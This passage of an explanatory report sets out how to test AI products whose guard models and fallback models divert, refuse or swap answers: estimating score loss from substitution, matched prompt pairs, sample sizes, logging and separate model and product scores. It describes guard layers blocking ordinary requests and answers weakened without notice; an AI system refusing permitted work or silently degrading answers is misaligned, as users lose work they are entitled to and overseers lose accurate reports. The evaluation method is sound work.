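For Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, the guard model diverted 74% of tasks (*d*), and the fallback models passed 16% of those (*v*). The share of diverted tasks that Fable 5.1 would have passed itself (*m*) is unknown. If it would have passed them as often as the tasks it did alone, *m* is 42% and substitution lowered the score by about 19 points. If it would have done no better than the fallback models, substitution did not lower the score. Only a test with the guard model off can narrow that range.

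The first version can also help detect hidden weakening. On tasks where the logs show that no layer acted, the full product should score about the same as the main model. If it scores clearly lower, either some other layer is changing the answers or the logs are wrong.

#### Keeping everything else the same

The software that runs an AI agent can affect its results more than the guard model does. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench. One OpenAI model passed 71.9% of trials in OpenAI's agent software and 34.5% in xAI's. A test that changed the safeguards and the software together couldn't show which one caused a difference in results. The model's version, effort setting and time limit also have to stay the same.

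Testers should write the prompts in matched pairs. One prompt might ask for help finding a memory error in a hospital's scheduling program, and the other might ask the same about a program that scans networks. If the guard model blocks only the second, the subject caused the block, not the difficulty. The set should also include ordinary requests from the product's users, because matched pairs near the boundary would by themselves exaggerate how often the layers act.

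Detecting small effects takes many tests. If a model normally passes 80% of its tasks, about 80 independent tasks per version give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 60%. Detecting a drop to 75% equally reliably takes about 1,100 per version. Running the same tasks through every version and comparing the results task by task usually reduces the number needed.

#### What the logs should record

For every request, the log should show:

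- which model wrote the answer;
- which layer acted, under which rule and at what point in the task;
- any text that the company added to the prompt;
- whether the request ended in an answer, a refusal or a technical error.

Okonkwo and colleagues show why testers also need to know the settings. They expected Opus 4.8 to have answered the 1,945 questions that Fable 5 refused, but their logs named Fable 5 every time. They took this as a sign that the safeguards didn't work as Anthropic had described. More likely, they used Anthropic's developer interface, where fallback to Opus 4.8 is off by default. Davidovich and colleagues kept the fallback that Claude Code uses by default, because that is what organizations deploy, and logged which model served each request. They found some fallback in 27.6% of Fable 5's trials.

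#### Reporting the model and the product separately

The model and the product need separate scores, so a company or tester should publish at least four figures: the main model's score, the product's score, the share of tasks on which a layer acted, and the fallback model's score by itself. A biologist choosing a subscription needs the product's score on biology. A safety researcher who wants to know what an attacker could do after getting past the guard model needs the main model's score.

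Outsiders can't produce all four, because Anthropic gives Mythos models only to selected partners, and switching off the safeguards for everyone would defeat their purpose. The company could let one of those partners test the models without safeguards in a closed setting and publish the totals. If the questions themselves are dangerous, it could publish only the scores.

Each figure also needs a date. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, so the 55.56% figure on GPQA Diamond describes an earlier version of the product, even though the underlying model may not have changed. A company should rerun the tests whenever it changes a guard model, a fallback model or an inserted warning, and keep the old results online so customers can see what changed.
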